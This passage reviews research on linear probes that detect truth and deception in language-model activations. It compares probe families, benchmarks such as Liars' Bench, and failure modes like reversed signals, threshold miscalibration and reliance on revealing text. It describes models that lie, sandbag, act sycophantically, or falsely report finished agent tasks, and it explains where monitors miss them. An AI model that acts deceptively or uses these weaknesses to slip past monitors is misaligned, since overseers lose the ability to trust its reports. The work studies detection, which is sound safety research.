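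Even a correct probability from a probe may not be the model's own degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. That person can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. Levinstein and Herrmann draw on a 2023 paper by Harding, which argues that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Probe accuracy is evidence only about the first condition. CCS also has a loss that is always lower for more extreme probabilities. Changing the probabilities of a statement and its negation from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001, however uncertain the model actually is.

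Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, and they don't conclude that models lack them. Keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

To test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, researchers need a model whose output is wrong in a known way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve tasks. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned "Bob". When checking addition, for instance, the mistake was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high.

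On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either one. The two differ only on Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues found that on Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the output. The same probe family could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the model "knows" better, depending on the layer. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe performed nearly as well on Alice's prompts as the best layer's.

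In the hardest test, they trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. They measured the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

(AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53).

The table gives averages over models and tasks. The lower figure is the AUROC, measured against the true answers, of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes. The upper figure is for a probe trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels. "Paired" probes receive activations for both possible answers.

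| Probe | Labels used to find the direction | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.68 |
| Mass-mean | Yes | 0.69 |
| LDA | Yes | 0.60 |
| Paired logistic regression | Yes | 0.75 |
| Paired mass-mean | Yes | 0.72 |
| CCS | No | 0.54 |
| Principal component of paired differences | No | 0.54 |

Paired logistic regression and CCS use the same activations, so most of the difference between 0.75 and 0.54 comes from the objective. The difference also depends on the task. CCS recovered 0.93 and paired logistic regression 0.92 when the task was to judge whether reviews were positive, but CCS recovered only 0.35 and paired logistic regression 0.86 when it was to judge whether one sentence implied another. A logistic regression trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an average AUROC of 0.862 across tasks, compared with 0.867 on Alice's, so the activations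 still contained information about the correct answers when the models answered as Bob. A researcher who used only CCS could have concluded instead that the models no longer represent the correct implication in that case.

CCS doesn't need labels, so Mallen and colleagues also trained it on all the prompts, including Bob's and the hard questions. Despite the extra data, the recovered share fell from 0.54 to 0.15. CCS did have the advantage that its performance on Alice's easy questions predicted its performance on Bob's hard ones well, whereas a logistic regression could do well on Alice's and fail badly on Bob's.

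The wording of the prompts sometimes mattered more than the probe. On Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 0.67 of the gap when all prompts followed one template, but −0.01 when they followed a mixture of ten or more. With the same change, logistic regression rose from 0.63 to 0.70. When every prompt in the mixture ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 0.52 of the gap.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's prompts without deciding which answer was true. They collected the log-odds from probes at every layer, fitted a Gaussian to those from Alice's easy questions, and flagged questions that lay far from its centre. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95. The detector did worse on tasks where the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so it was probably responding in part to the change in how the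 models answered, and not only to the name.

A quirky model may answer Bob's prompts wrongly because training taught it a different task for them, in which case it may not be lying, since it may hold no belief that contradicts its answer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) argues that lie detectors need testing on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they output. Cooney built 13 such models and checked their hidden beliefs using their written reasoning and further tasks. Two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities all did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

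### Truth and polarity

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) argues that the failures on negated statements occur because a model represents truth in a plane rather than along a single direction. One direction in the plane corresponds to truth in general, and the other depends on polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out anything unrelated to truth, the activation is then roughly

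*x* = τ*g* + τπ*q*,

where *g* is the general truth direction and *q* the polarity-sensitive one. The product τπ is an exclusive-or of truth and negation, so this is another case of a model giving such a combination its own direction.

The difference between true and false statements is 2(*g* + *q*) for affirmative statements and 2(*g* − *q*) for negated ones. As in the earlier example with the product term κ*ab*, a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements works on negated ones only if the product's direction, *q*, is shorter than *g*. If *q* and *g* are equally long, the two differences are perpendicular and the probe is at chance. If *q* is longer, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones.

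The plots by Marks and Tegmark show all three cases in LLaMA-2-13B. City statements and their negations separate in opposite directions in the early layers, perpendicular directions further on, and aligned directions in later layers. Levinstein and Herrmann's accuracies of 37% to 41% would fit a long *q*, although their probes weren't linear.

The formula also suggests that training the same kind of probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements should help, because *q* then cancels out of the difference between the class means and the mass-mean direction becomes *g*. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, adding negated city statements improved the probes' accuracy on negated Spanish statements and raised the effect of the mass-mean direction on the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.77 to 0.85.

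Bürger and colleagues instead built a classifier, TTPD, that estimates both directions from simple labelled statements. *Truth is Universal* reports that TTPD labelled 94% of simple statements correctly. In more realistic scenarios where the model produced the lies, TTPD reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The plane appeared in several models from the Gemma and LLaMA families.

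A reader of Bürger's summary asked whether *g* might be a mixture of features, such as truth and being written in English. If so, a probe along *g* could fail on French text, as earlier probes had failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger agreed that the experiments couldn't rule this out, since nobody can test every change in the data, but pointed out that *g* had worked on new subjects, sentence types and punctuation.

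*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) looked for a truth axis in Qwen2.5-1.5B using the differences between paired true and false statements, without training a classifier. The axis had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a trained linear probe. The paper attributes the gap to information that the single axis discards. But the trained probe also uses only one direction, so the gap shows the effect of choosing that direction by training a classifier. It doesn't by itself show that truth needs a second dimension.

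### True, false or neither

All of these probes must place every statement somewhere between true and false. A model may have no information either way, for example about a town that never appeared in its training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers therefore need a third label, "neither". They also criticise reading only the last token of a statement and treating human labels as a guide to what the model knows.

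To get statements a model can't know anything about, researchers invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They mixed these statements with true and false ones about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Binary probes could return "neither" when their scores were too uncertain, but they often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence.

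Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, sAwMIL, reads every token. It first trains a support vector machine to find the most informative tokens in each statement, starting from the point where the statement becomes true or false, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It then trains a second support vector machine on these tokens. Three such probes detect true, false and neither, and a final step combines their scores into three probabilities. sAwMIL did better than the binary probes and transferred better to other subjects. An ordinary three-way support vector machine on the last token also did much better than the binary probes, so a good part of the gain came from using three labels rather than from the more complicated training.

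The results are evidence for a separate signal for statements about unknown things, but the probe might be recognising made-up words rather than missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that using invented names to stand in for unknown things needs further validation. A better test would use real towns and medicines that the model being tested has never encountered.

They also conclude that truth and falsehood aren't opposites, because the directions for "true" and "false" aren't exactly opposite. The three-way setup can produce this result even when truth and falsehood are exact opposites. Suppose the average activation is (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 3) for neither. Subtracting the average of the other two classes gives a direction of (1.5, −1.5) for true statements and (−1.5, −1.5) for false ones. These directions are perpendicular because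 each also has to separate its class from the "neither" statements. The finding shows that "neither" doesn't lie halfway between true and false, but true and false could still be opposite ends of a single axis.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's intervention test ranked probes differently from Marks and Tegmark's. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad moved the activation just before a statement's decisive words and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct words than of random ones. The mass-mean direction had the weakest effect, at 0.155, compared with 0.411 for TTPD and 0.439 for sAwMIL. Marks and Tegmark had moved activations at the end of a statement and measured whether the model labelled it true. A direction that changes how a model labels a statement need not be the one that most helps it complete the statement correctly, so neither experiment establishes a general ranking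 of probes.

### Recent tests of transfer

A model could plausibly learn a general representation of truth because it helps to predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer network on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so the truth of earlier statements helped to predict later ones. The network first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly. Experiments on pretrained language models supported the same explanation.

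Researchers still dispute whether large models have one such direction for all subjects. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that different tasks have unrelated truth directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that no general direction exists. A probe trained on one subject may have found a mixture of general and specific directions.

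Ying and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others but almost completely failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on two further datasets. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because the user expected false ones.

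Both failures depend partly on what the labels mean. A model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have revised its estimate instead of lying, in which case a truth probe should not react. The second dataset reverses the usual labels. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. Reversing the probe's scores to match factual truth would raise this to 0.72, so it had evidently learned something about facts.

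Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, and it did well on every one. They take this as confirmation that general truth directions exist, which is correct under their definition of a truth direction as any direction along which true and false statements separate. But such a direction can exist even if the model has no common representation of truth. Suppose truth in geography varies only along one coordinate, and truth in medicine only along another. The sum of the two coordinates then separates true from false in both subjects. The steering results also give some reason for caution, because directions specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers, whereas the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

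Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer. For a probe with weights *w*ₐ from one dataset and another with weights *w*ᵦ from the test dataset, they computed

*w*ₐᵀ*Cw*ᵦ / √((*w*ₐᵀ*Cw*ₐ)(*w*ᵦᵀ*Cw*ᵦ)),

where *C* is the covariance of the test activations. This explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions, and the ordinary cosine gives the rest just as much weight. Two probes can therefore look nearly perpendicular and still agree on almost every statement.

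The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This makes its success less surprising, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of a nearly perfect probe must also be accurate. Computing this correlation requires a probe trained on labels from the new dataset, so researchers can use it to explain a failure to transfer but not to predict one on unlabelled data.

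The training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant also affects how well probes transfer. In the original Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected when the model agreed with a user's wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat version, the AUROC fell to 0.59. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore miss the same behaviour after further training.

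Personas remain a problem for current probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes it tested from earlier work failed to flag the falsehoods, and the failures were worst when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. A probe can score well by recognising the character if only the incorrect answers come from a conspiracy theorist, but when the correct answers do too, it has to distinguish what is true from what the character believes.

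## Probes for deception

Truth probes and deception probes have different targets. A model that learned the wrong year for a battle and repeats it says something false, but it isn't lying, because it believes its answer. Cooney follows a common definition on which a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a model fine-tuned to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts more than lies as deception, including reports in which a software agent omits a problem it observed or describes it evasively, even if every sentence is true. An ideal truth probe would flag the wrong year but not the evasive report, while an ideal deception probe would flag only the report.

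### Training on instructions to deceive

Researchers have few verified examples of models that lie on their own initiative, so they train most deception probes on models told to lie. They usually start from the method in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains and builds on. The researcher supplies the same simple fact as the model's reply to two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one, and discards the last five tokens. This leaves a fragment such as "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false. The researcher then trains a logistic regression to predict from each remaining token's activation which prompt came before it.

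The label records the instruction the model was given. That instruction may change the activations because the model intends to mislead, because it is playing a character, or because the word "deceptive" appeared shortly before. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported strong results on data very different from their training set. Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 from that work, on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. The reported detection rate was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney repeated the work and corrected the threshold, the detection rate on role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

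The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of these averages on harmless responses. The released code took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores, pooled across all harmless responses. Correcting this can raise the threshold and so catch fewer lies, even though averages are usually less extreme than single token scores. This can happen if the high-scoring harmless responses are short, because they contribute few tokens to the pool. Suppose 98 responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 5. The 99th percentile is then 0 for token scores and 5 for response averages.

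### Seven probes and four kinds of lie

Later tests were less favourable. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) summarises the results of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models produced themselves. On most of the benchmark's seven datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs performed close to chance at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

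Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether other probes would do better. They used Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a 24-billion-parameter model, and four of the benchmark's datasets:

- In the convincing game, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In gender secret, a fine-tuned version of the model denies knowing the user's gender, although its training taught it the answer.
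- In harm-pressure choice, the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about hazardous knowledge after showing elsewhere that it knows the right one.
- In harm-pressure knowledge report, the model denies knowing the answer to such a question.

Moustafa and colleagues trained their probes on the benchmark's training examples and on examples from DolusChat, a collection of honest and dishonest chatbot replies. Besides logistic regression and the mass-mean probe, they used three more elaborate probes. Truth2D first projects the activation onto a plane intended to separate truth from polarity. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from the activations and repeats. A truncated polynomial probe adds products of coordinates to the linear score.

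Two more probes read the activation after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", to which the researchers supplied the answer "No". Like the other five transferred probes, the follow-up probe used no labels from the test datasets. The researchers trained the upper-bound probe on half of each test dataset and tested it on the other half. The table gives AUROCs at 20% and 66% of the model's depth.

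| Dataset and depth | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | Truth2D | INLP | Truncated polynomial | Follow-up | Upper-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game, 20% | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Convincing game, 66% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret, 20% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret, 66% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
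| Harm-pressure choice, 20% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Harm-pressure choice, 66% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Knowledge report, 20% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Knowledge report, 66% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

The probe family matters most in the convincing game at the deeper layer. There, two linear probes trained on the same examples score very differently, with logistic regression at 0.84 and the mass-mean probe at 0.44. A researcher who used only the mass-mean probe would conclude that nothing learned from the training lies carries over to this game, while one who used logistic regression would conclude that most of it does.

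On the other datasets, the families mostly succeed or fail together. The six transferred probes average between 0.41 and 0.48. Scores above and below 0.5 cancel out in these averages, so an average near 0.5 doesn't mean that a probe found nothing. All six score below 0.2 on the knowledge reports at the deeper layer. An analysis of variance on their 24 scores at that layer attributes about 81% of the variance to the dataset and 5% to the probe. The other 14% comes from particular combinations of probe and dataset, such as the mass-mean probe's failure in the convincing game.

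Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths and did no significance tests. On a second model, Gemma-2-27B, the polynomial probe scored 0.54 on the knowledge reports and logistic regression scored 0.35. Some of the low scores on harm-pressure choice may also come from wrong labels. Cooney had another model check this dataset's responses from Llama-3.3-70B, and the checking model disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the supposed lies.

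### Scores far below 0.5

With an AUROC of 0.13, logistic regression gives a randomly chosen honest response a higher deception score than a randomly chosen lie 87% of the time, so the signal is reversed rather than absent. Reversing the scores would fix this, but a researcher needs labelled knowledge reports to discover that the scores are reversed. The same change would also lower the AUROC in the convincing game from 0.84 to 0.16.

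Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. Al Zami and colleagues' data on Llama-3.3-70B suggest a simpler explanation. In the knowledge reports, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest responses. A rule that flags every denial therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that scored denials lower than claims of knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.084, even if it didn't detect lying itself.

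The direction of the signal can also depend on the layer. Al Zami and colleagues trained a logistic regression on instruction pairs and tested it on the Llama knowledge reports. It scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. However, 2.5% of random directions at layer 40 scored at least 0.926, so the layer 40 result is less impressive than it looks.

The upper-bound probe's score of 0.95 on the Mistral knowledge reports shows that a classifier can separate those lies from honest responses, but it doesn't show that the transferred probes would have succeeded with a better probe family. The upper-bound probe and the probe that scored 0.13 are both logistic regressions, but they differ in training data and readout. The upper-bound probe was trained on data from the same dataset as the test, and it reads one token after a follow-up question instead of averaging over the response. The difference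 in readout is also a difference in family, because the definition of a family used here includes the tokens a probe reads.

The follow-up probe is a logistic regression with the same readout as the upper-bound probe, but it scored 0.12 at the deeper layer, so most of the difference between 0.12 and 0.95 must come from the training data. Moustafa and colleagues didn't train a probe on the knowledge reports' own response tokens, so it isn't clear whether the follow-up question helped. The upper-bound probe could also have learned to recognise denials, which would have been enough for an AUROC above 0.9 on Llama's responses.

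### The probe family compared with prompts and training data

To measure how much the design of the training set matters, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the facts in the replies, the tokens and the layer. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

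All 2,000 probes were logistic regressions, so these figures can't show whether prompts matter more than the probe family. The shares also depend on how widely each factor varied. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 new pairs of prompts, including seven controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, but they tried only three layers on Gemma, all from the middle of the network onwards. The results on the knowledge reports show that changing the layer can reverse a conclusion.

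They then looked for better prompts, including pairs written for 16 types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. Across ten test datasets, the default prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a small validation set, gave 0.721. Choosing the best of the targeted probes separately for each dataset gave 0.797, which is 0.108 above the default. The largest improvement, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on questions where the model plays a role that pressures it to lie, such as a company's spokesperson.

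The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues used the test labels to choose the probes. The best of 16 probes would look better than average even if they differed only by chance. But when they chose a probe using one half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% expected by chance. On artificial examples of each type of deception, the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. Cooney tried the more varied training sets on 31 models and found no general improvement. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, though the score rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5-27B.

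Von Klinski and colleagues provide a cleaner test of how training data affects probes. They asked models simple questions and told them how to format the answer, then compared a correct answer in the wrong format with an incorrect one in the right format. For example, the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the linear probes from earlier work had an AUROC below 0.4. The probes had learned to treat following an instruction as a sign of truth, because the two usually go together in their training data. One of these probes, a logistic regression on simple facts, scored 0.105. Von Klinski and colleagues kept its form but expanded its training data with a third topic and examples in which the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. The new probe scored 1.000, although they had chosen the additional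 examples with this kind of failure in mind.

The same study contains evidence that the training objective matters too. Two of the earlier probes used the same facts and instructions that differed by only one word. One probe took the first principal component of the paired differences, and the other was a logistic regression. When true and false answers came from the same fictional persona, the first scored 0.824 and the second scored 0.438, which is worse than chance. The objective may not account for the whole gap, because the instructions differed slightly and the researchers chose the layers by different rules.

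Results on whether larger probes detect deception better are mixed. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained four probe architectures on the same data to detect when an agent was secretly working on a second task. Two of them, one linear and one a small neural network, read a single token at each layer and average over several layers. The other two combine information from many tokens and layers. On most of the larger models, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, however, the linear probe reached 0.89, the small neural network 0.94 and the two broader probes 0.98. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varied the size of a neural-network probe from 1,200 to 30,000 parameters on Liars' Bench. Larger probes were better at detecting types of lie that were missing from the training data, but access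 to more layers didn't always help.

These studies suggest that the prompts and training data usually matter more than the form of the probe. Logistic regression was nearly perfect on nine of Natarajan and colleagues' ten datasets when it was trained on part of the same dataset, so a more flexible probe could add little there. But none of these studies used many prompts and several probe families in the same experiment, which a direct comparison would need.

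More varied training data doesn't necessarily help. Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic regressions on only fabrications, only exaggerations, only omissions, or all three. The best choice varied by dataset and layer, but it was never the mixture of all three.

### From many tokens to one score

A response has many tokens, but a monitor needs a single score for it. Every way of combining the tokens assumes something about where the evidence is. Averaging suits evidence spread over the whole response, while taking the highest token score suits evidence concentrated in a few words. Reading only the last token works if the model has gathered the evidence there.

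Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the probe's scores for the tokens of an honest response are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. In a deceptive response from one model, five tokens have a mean of 2 instead. This raises the average score by 0.1, which is also its standard deviation, so averaging gives an AUROC of 0.76. Taking the maximum gives about 0.85. In a second model, the same total difference is spread evenly, so each token in a deceptive response has a mean of 0.1. Averaging still gives 0.76, but the maximum gives only about 0.57. A researcher who always used the maximum would conclude that the second model hides its deception much better, although the total difference in mean scores is the same for both models.

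An attention probe learns from the data which tokens to use. In the version that EleutherAI describes, each part of the probe, called a head, computes

*s* = Σₜ *a*ₜ (*v*·*x*ₜ), with *a*ₜ proportional to exp(*q*·*x*ₜ + *pt*),

where *x*ₜ is the activation at token *t* and the weights *a*ₜ add up to 1. Training chooses *v*, which plays the role of an ordinary linear probe, as well as *q* and *p*, which decide how much each token counts. If *q* and *p* are zero, this is a linear probe on the average activation. If *p* is very large, only the last token counts.

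EleutherAI compared attention probes with simpler ones on small Gemma models, using tasks such as sorting news articles and detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training. Probes that average over tokens beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets and lost to them on another. Attention probes were mostly about as good as whichever was better, and using eight heads helped. But they weren't clearly better than last-token probes on the second collection. An attention probe can imitate a last-token probe as closely as one likes, so any shortfall there must come from training. Averaging probes also did better with one standard optimiser than with another.

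A truncated polynomial probe instead assumes that some of the evidence lies in products of coordinates. Moustafa and colleagues trained their probes on individual tokens but tested them on the average activation of a response, which can put such a probe at a disadvantage. A linear probe is unaffected, because its score on the average activation equals the average of its token scores. But suppose a coordinate is +1 on half of the tokens and −1 on the other half. Its square is 1 at every token, while the square of its average is 0, so a probe that relies on the square loses the signal. This may be one reason why the polynomial probe did no better than logistic regression on Mistral. Polynomial terms also grow quickly outside the range of the training data. If a new kind of text triples a coordinate, the linear term triples, but the squared term becomes nine times as large.

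### High AUROC and few detections

A probe with an excellent AUROC can still miss most deception at the threshold someone would use in practice. Zhang and colleagues gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and online shopping, and pressured them by, for example, breaking a tool or threatening to stop using them. Another language model then compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions. One agent ran out of queries before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the emails in question.

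Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts of Gemini agents to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a logistic regression on that model's activations. They scored each transcript by its highest token score. The probe therefore shows how a reader of the transcript represents the deception and has no access to the Gemini agent's internal state. It separated transcripts with explicit false claims from others with an AUROC of 0.979. But with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it detected only 7 of the 37 transcripts with explicit false claims (18.9%). It detected 21 at a 2% rate and all 37 at 5%.

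These figures are compatible because a few high-scoring honest transcripts can push a strict threshold above the scores of most deceptive ones, as with the outliers in the Gaussian example. If 2% of honest transcripts scored higher than 81% of the deceptive ones and every other honest-deceptive pair were ranked correctly, the AUROC would still be 0.984.

Zhang and colleagues count detections per transcript but false alarms per turn, and a transcript has 16 turns on average. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag 15% of honest transcripts. Given the AUROC, however, at most 2.6% of honest transcripts can be above the threshold, because each of these outscores the 81.1% of deceptive transcripts below it, and only 2.1% of honest-deceptive pairs are in the wrong order. The detection rate is uncertain because there are only 37 positive examples, and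 its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 34%.

Even a false positive rate of 1% can be too high if deception is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, a monitor that catches 19% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 19 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

A threshold set on one kind of text can also fail on another. The logistic regression that reached 0.936 on the Llama knowledge reports flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, because they all scored below the top 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Recalibrating on honest knowledge reports could lower the threshold, but that requires collecting such reports first. With thresholds set on each dataset's own honest responses, Al Zami and colleagues found that none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any of four models at a false positive rate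 of 1%.

Recall without a false positive rate is even less informative than AUROC. In the convincing game, Moustafa and colleagues' mass-mean probe caught 90% of the lies at the deeper layer with a threshold of 0.5, but its AUROC was 0.44, so it must also have flagged about half of the honest responses or more. Each honest response below the threshold scores lower than at least 90% of the lies, so if more than half of the honest responses were below it, the AUROC would be above 0.45.

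### What the text gives away

A deception probe may rely on words that anyone could read in the transcript. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as an instruction in the prompt or a remark in the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points out of 100, depending on the setting.

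They also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the tests that left the revealing text in place. This second comparison is less direct, because the extra training may also have changed how the model represents the behaviour. A probe could then fail even if the activations contain as much information as before.

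Textual evidence is good evidence for a monitor, and a probe may detect it with less compute than a second language model would need. But developers want probes most for lies that leave no trace in the text. In knowledge reports, for example, the same denial can be honest or a lie depending on what the model knows. Al Zami and colleagues note that a language model judging the transcripts was the strongest detector on Liars' Bench overall but couldn't detect these lies.

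To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the 78 lies and 112 honest responses from Llama-3.3-70B that consisted of exactly "I do not know the answer." At layer 40, the AUROC of the logistic regression trained on instruction pairs dropped from 0.936 to 0.779, while the top 2.5% of random directions reached at least 0.733. Some signal remained, then, when the replies were identical. But the lies and the honest responses answered different questions, so this signal may come from the questions rather than from the model's knowledge that its answer is false.

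## How to tell a limit of the probe from a fact about the model

A deception probe may score near chance because the model has no representation of deception, or because it has one that the probe couldn't find. Null results like this are hard to interpret unless you know the probe's statistical power, the chance that it detects a signal of a given size if the signal exists. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) works out this power for linear probes for social bias in language models.

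### The power of a probe

Hai and Li consider datasets in which only some texts carry information about the label. If the label is gender, for example, "He is a doctor" is informative and "The person is a doctor" is not. Suppose a share α of the texts is informative, and their activations form two Gaussian clusters, one per class, with the same covariance and a Mahalanobis separation of *s*. The other texts have random labels, and their activations form a third cluster halfway between these two.

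AUROC compares a random positive example with a random negative one. With probability α², both are informative, and the best linear probe orders them correctly with probability Φ(*s*/√2). With probability 2α(1−α), only one is informative, so the distance between their clusters is half as large. In the remaining cases, the order is a coin toss. Adding these up gives

AUROC = α²Φ(*s*/√2) + 2α(1−α)Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2.

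With *s* = 8, a linear probe can separate the informative texts almost perfectly. But if only 30% of the texts are informative, the AUROC is 0.09 × 1.000 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.245, or about 0.75. This low score comes entirely from the dataset, but a researcher might conclude from it that the model represents gender only moderately well. A nonlinear probe wouldn't help, because no classifier can exceed this value under these assumptions.

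The share of informative texts also determines how many examples a test needs. If there is no signal and the classes are equally large, the AUROC on *n* held-out examples varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3*n*). For weak signals, the smallest share that a test can detect is therefore about

α = 2.05(*z*₁ + *z*₂) / (*s*√*n*),

where *z*₁ depends on the false positive rate and *z*₂ on the power. For a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, they are 1.64 and 0.84. If *s* = 1 and α = 0.3, the formula gives about 290 held-out examples. The exact law, which puts the AUROC at 0.58, gives about 310. With only 100 examples, the test would miss the signal about 60% of the time.

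The short formula is wrong for strong signals. Once *s* exceeds about 6, greater separation hardly raises the AUROC, so the detectable share depends only on *n*. With 300 examples, at least 5% to 6% of the texts must be informative for the test to have a 50% chance of success.

Cross-validation increases the number of examples needed. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, repeating the cross-validation with five random splits. When they treated the five results as independent, the test gave false positives 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%. They corrected this by multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4, which raises the requirement in the example from 310 to about 610.

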